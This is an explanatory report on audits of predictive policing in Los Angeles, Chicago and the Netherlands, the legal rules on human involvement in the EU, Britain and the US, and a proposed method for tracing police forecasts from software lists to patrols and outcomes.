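Auditors in Los Angeles looked much more closely at the work of analysts and patrol officers. The Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the police department, ordered the audit in August 2018 after a public meeting about the department's use of data. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) covers PredPol and LASER, which had separate parts for people and places.

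The part that dealt with people was a points system. Analysts in each police area read arrest reports, investigation reports and officers' notes on people they had questioned, and chose whom to score. From 2017, a person got 5 points for being a gang member, 5 for being on parole or probation, 5 for each arrest for violent crime in the past two years, 5 for each incident involving a gun in the same period and 1 for each "quality police contact". The 12 people with the most points went on a list of "chronic offenders". The area's commander approved the list and assigned officers to follow up.

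The inspector general's staff visited eight areas and found that they ran the programme differently. Five areas took names from officers informally, and two did not use the points. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime, although the programme was meant to reduce violence. Two areas never followed up, while another told patrol officers to try to contact people on the list every day.

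The department's database had the same problems. Of the 637 people in it, 112 had no points. Only 255 had a detailed breakdown of their points, and 44% of those had at most one arrest for violent crime. The inspector general thought staff often had compelling local reasons to depart from the rules, but warned that informal referrals might bypass any documented check on who was selected.

Officers received bulletins about people on the list. The approved version warned that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop or an arrest. One area's bulletins instead told officers to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". The auditors chose 101 people for closer review and received no bulletin for 42 of them.

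The auditors also classified about 2,250 database entries on what had happened to people on the list. About 20% described attempts to find people or check that they were complying with parole or probation, and officers could not find the person in 70% of these. Another 34% recorded arrests and 14% recorded stops, but the auditors usually could not tell whether the programme had prompted them. They concluded that the programme's direct impact on most people seemed limited, but this conclusion is tentative because the entries they could not explain include the most intrusive kinds of police contact.

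People on the active list were 53% Hispanic, 31% Black and 15% white. Among people arrested for serious violent crimes, the shares were 49%, 34% and 12%. The list roughly matched the racial and ethnic makeup of the department's own arrests, but the comparison cannot show whether those arrests already reflected bias.

For the place-based programmes, the auditors had location data from police cars. In January 2019, cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol cells. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less, so most were probably cars driving through or past. The two busiest cells contained police buildings. A few very long visits raised the average to about 3 minutes. In the department's earlier trial of PredPol's method, officers had logged visits of about 20 minutes.

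The records could also be badly wrong. In the Devonshire area, one system showed 3,877 hours of patrol in PredPol cells during 2018 and another showed 901. In the Harbor area, the figures were 9 hours and 373. In LASER's zones, out-of-service cars, many of them parked at police buildings inside the zones, accounted for 51% of the recorded hours. The department argued that a parked police car also deters crime, but a commander who took the total for active patrol would have overestimated it by about a factor of two.

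Violent crime fell by 5% in LASER's zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% outside them. The inspector general cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from such figures, but was less careful about the earlier trial. The inspector general's report repeated the claim that patrols guided by the model had reduced crime twice as much as patrols guided by analysts, although the researchers had not tested that difference.

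The department stopped entering data on chronic offenders after the public meeting, before the audit had produced any findings. Courthouse News reported in April 2019 that the department would end the programme and revise its place-based strategies. The department kept using PredPol for another year, until the police chief, Michel Moore, dropped it to save money during the pandemic, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The audit may have contributed to the decisions to end the programme and drop PredPol.

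### Chicago: what commanders thought a score meant

Chicago's police department told the city's inspector general in August 2019 that it would shut down its person-based forecasts, and did so on 1 November. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (January 2020) examines the last version of the Strategic Subject List and the model that replaced it. The auditors analysed police data and arrest reports, read training materials, directives and emails to the mayor's office, and interviewed police staff, the model's developer and outside experts.

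Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for speeding, received a score. By July 2018, 399,412 people had one. The model was supposed to forecast who would be a victim as well as who would shoot, but gunshot victims who had never been arrested had no score. The department explained that people without an arrest had no identification number in its system.

The scores were also out of date, because the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. Someone who stayed out of trouble during that period kept their old score, and someone first arrested then had none.

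Commanders had little help in interpreting the scores. Their only training material described the third version of the model and listed a variable that the fifth version no longer used. Two commanders knew of no formal training. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. In the department's own data, 16.3% of people with a score were confirmed gang members. An officer with this misconception could treat almost anyone with a score as a gang suspect.

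All sworn officers could look up the scores, and nobody monitored how they used them. Outside agencies also received scores, although senior staff told the auditors that none had access. The county sheriff had received them under a formal agreement, police sometimes sent them to prosecutors, and emails to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether someone involved in a shooting had a score. From 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read.

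Police used the scores to help decide which people to notify that they were at risk. Under the department's rules, a person who had received such a notice might face harsher charges if they were later arrested, even if no court had convicted them of the earlier offences that contributed to their score.

The department had received $3.8 million in federal grants for the models. RAND evaluated the first version, but police were using the fifth by the time it published the results. Nobody evaluated versions two to five. When the department decided to end the programme, it still had not obtained the model from the university that built it, so it could not have run the model without the university's help.

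The auditors recommended deleting the scores, telling commanders that the models were no longer in use, and making sure outside agencies lost access. They also advised the department to check whether officers' other methods of identifying people at risk had any empirical basis. Otherwise, the department might replace a poor model with hunches that were no better.

The table compares what the three audits covered.

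| Step | Netherlands, 2022 | Los Angeles, 2019 | Chicago, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model | Safeguards, but not accuracy | Points for a sample of people; no test of PredPol's model | Old scores, data errors and missing evaluations |
| Choices by analysts | Not examined for CAS | Visits to eight areas and a review of the database | Not examined |
| Choices by commanders | Not examined for CAS | Approval and follow-up in each area | Interviews about what scores meant |
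| Action by officers | Not examined for CAS | Car locations and database entries | Arrest reports that mentioned scores, but no count of how officers responded |
| Effect on crime | Not measured | Crime totals, without a firm conclusion | Not measured |

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Dutch inspectors examined another person-based forecast in early 2026. The probation service uses algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year to help estimate whether someone will reoffend, and judges use the resulting reports in sentencing and decisions on early release. The inspectors found that the system is wrong 20% of the time and that one of its algorithms, Oxrec, does not meet the standards for government use (DutchNews.nl, 2026). If the error rate applies to all the cases, about 8,800 a year get a wrong forecast. The rate does not show how often the system overestimated or underestimated the risk, or how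 often probation staff corrected the mistake.

A second audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Little insight into effectiveness of over euro 3 billion of police spending* (2026), covers criminal investigations rather than forecasting. It reports that police do not record details of the outcomes of investigations they start themselves. Missing records like these would also hinder an audit of forecasting, because nobody could compare the results of police initiatives that began with a forecast and those that began with an officer's idea.

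Campaigners have gone further than official auditors. *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* (Wahl, 2025) summarises a study of Belgium, France, Germany and Spain in which Statewatch called for a ban on the systems it had examined. Statewatch had no official powers to inspect police records, and it found that secrecy prevented people from challenging the results.

### Registers, impact assessments and ethics committees

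Most audits come years after a system has started. Public registers and impact assessments are meant to reveal problems earlier, and CAS eventually had both. The police argued in 2022 that the law did not require an impact assessment, but they later carried out one on human rights. According to the Algorithm Register, they also reviewed the risks every year. The register entry does not include figures on how often the staff's recommendations differed from the forecasts.

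Registers also miss many systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The police had 23 systems, more than any other organisation. The auditors concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. An organisation that does so under the EU's rules avoids most of the duties that would expose a wrong classification.

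An ethics committee can question a project during its development. West Midlands Police, in England, and the elected commissioner who oversees the force have had an independent data ethics committee since 2019. Its members review proposals for data analysis, advise the chief constable and publish their papers. In 2020 they considered a Home Office-funded model to forecast who would commit serious gun or knife violence. The developers had found a coding error that made the early results look far more accurate than they were, and the police did not put the model into use.

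The committee's advice does not bind the chief constable, and its members see mainly what the force brings to them. They can ask how officers will use a score, but they need records of what officers do on the street to learn how it is actually used.

### The law on human involvement

The EU's AI Act treats forecasts about people very differently from forecasts about places. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned forecasting a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

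Other software that forecasts whether a person will offend or reoffend is in the Act's high-risk category. Van Weel lists the requirements for this category, which include risk management, good data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Under the Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The police force must give them the necessary training and authority. It does not have to count how often they disagree with the software, though such a count would help show whether the oversight works.

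Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Under the original timetable, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring into line older systems whose design does not change significantly. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be registered, but police systems go into a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

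The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 bars police from taking a decision based solely on automated processing if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them, unless national law allows it and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. An officer who accepts every score without checking it defeats the purpose of this rule, but an outsider would need records of the officer's decisions to prove it.

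An ordinary place-based forecast falls outside the ban, and usually outside the high-risk duties and the directive's limit, because it scores a cell on a map and makes no decision about a person. This was true of CAS even though its later version counted the known suspects living near each cell. If an analyst adds a suspect's name to a briefing by hand, the map does not become a person-based system, because the software has not assessed that suspect. This changes if the software itself uses the map to score individuals.

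Under general law, officers in a flagged cell still need legal grounds for a stop and may not discriminate. Van Weel saw no need for restrictions beyond the AI Act, although the Act's strictest rules would not have covered the system he was asked about.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2025 Parliament changed data protection law to let police make more automated decisions about people, meaning decisions in which no person is meaningfully involved. People affected by significant automated decisions generally have the right to learn of them, contest them and ask for human intervention, and the rules are stricter for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. As in the EU, these rules concern decisions about individuals, so they do not normally apply to a map of knife crime.

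Equality law requires public bodies in Britain to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never properly checking whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. The same reasoning could apply to a force that buys a place-based forecast and never examines which neighbourhoods it flags. The Dutch auditors similarly faulted the police for failing to check CAS.

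The United States has no federal law on crime forecasting by local police. The Constitution requires reasonable suspicion for a stop, which is why the wording of the Los Angeles bulletins mattered. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects and provide human oversight, but it does not bind city police. Some cities have made their own rules. Santa Cruz, California, whose police were among the first to use PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020. In most of the country, therefore, a police chief can adopt a place-based forecast without having to record who edits it or what patrols do with it.

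### Following a forecast from the software to the street

Auditors could examine the human steps if police kept the list at every stage. A Chicago audit of a different technology came close to this. The Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) analysed every alert from the city's gunshot detection system over 17 months, along with the street stops that auditors could confirm had followed from one. The system reports sounds that sensors have just picked up rather than forecasting crime, but police could link forecasts to stops in the same way.

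An audit of the whole chain would need five records:

| Record | What police should save | What auditors can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Software's list | Every location and score, before anyone edits them | What patrols would have received without an analyst |
| Analyst's list | Locations kept, dropped or added, with a short reason | How much the analyst changed |
| Briefing | The final locations and the recommended action | Whether a commander or sergeant made further changes |
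| Patrol record | Arrivals, departures, stops and uneventful visits | Whether officers went there and what they did |
| Outcomes | Later crimes, arrests and complaints, and whether a resident or an officer reported each crime | Whether the choices helped and whom they affected |

Suppose the software forecasts 560 locations for a police station in one week. The analyst puts 20 locations in the briefing, 8 of which are not on the software's list. Patrols visit 15 of the 20.

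substitution rate = added locations / briefed locations = 8 / 20 = 40%

compliance = visited locations / briefed locations = 15 / 20 = 75%

The analyst has also dropped 548 of the software's 560 locations, or 98%. The substitution rate does not count these removals. An analyst who picked 20 of the 560 and added none would have a substitution rate of zero but would still have made most of the decisions about where police went.

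The compliance rate also needs a breakdown by who chose each location. If officers visited 15 of 20 locations, compliance is 75% whether they went to all 12 of the software's and 3 of the analyst's 8, or to all 8 of the analyst's and 7 of the software's 12. In the first case, they skipped most of the analyst's additions.

Auditors must also decide what counts as a visit. In the Los Angeles data, only 26% of visits to PredPol cells lasted at least a minute, and 8% lasted at least five minutes. If patrols visit 15 of the 20 locations named at a briefing, compliance is 75%, but it falls to 55% if auditors exclude 4 visits in which a car only drove past. Officers would also have passed through some of the locations without the briefing. If patrols visit 60% of similar locations that nobody mentioned, the briefing accounts for only 15 percentage points of the 75%.

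To judge whether the analyst improved the list, auditors should compare the 20 briefed locations with the software's own top 20, which patrols would have received if the analyst had just shortened the list. Comparing them with all 560 would overstate the analyst's contribution, because most of those have lower scores. If the 12 locations the analyst kept were all in the top 20, auditors need only compare the 8 the analyst added with the 8 they replaced.

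Patrols complicate this comparison because they may prevent crime in the added locations. To avoid this, the police could leave a random half of the added locations out of the briefing. Auditors would then check that patrols had rarely visited either these hidden locations or the displaced ones, and compare crime in the two groups.

This takes a lot of data. If 2% of the displaced locations and 4% of the added ones have a crime in a given week, auditors would need about 1,100 unpatrolled locations of each kind to detect the difference reliably. A station that hides 4 added locations a week would take more than five years to collect enough. Twenty stations working together could do it in about 14 weeks, or somewhat longer if the same locations keep reappearing.

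Withholding some of the added locations from officers at random also helps to measure what patrols achieve. Auditors can compare later crime in those locations with crime in the added locations that officers were told about. They should also compare stops, searches, arrests and complaints between the two groups, and check which residents the extra police activity affects. To learn whether patrols also work in the locations the software chose, the police would have to withhold some of those too.

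Crime in the cell is the wrong measure of success for some of an analyst's additions. For example, when a burglar moves to a new address, an analyst may add it so that officers will check whether he is obeying a curfew. Success might then mean an arrest, or fewer burglaries in another part of the city. The analyst should therefore write down the purpose of the addition before the patrol goes out, so that auditors can judge it by that purpose.
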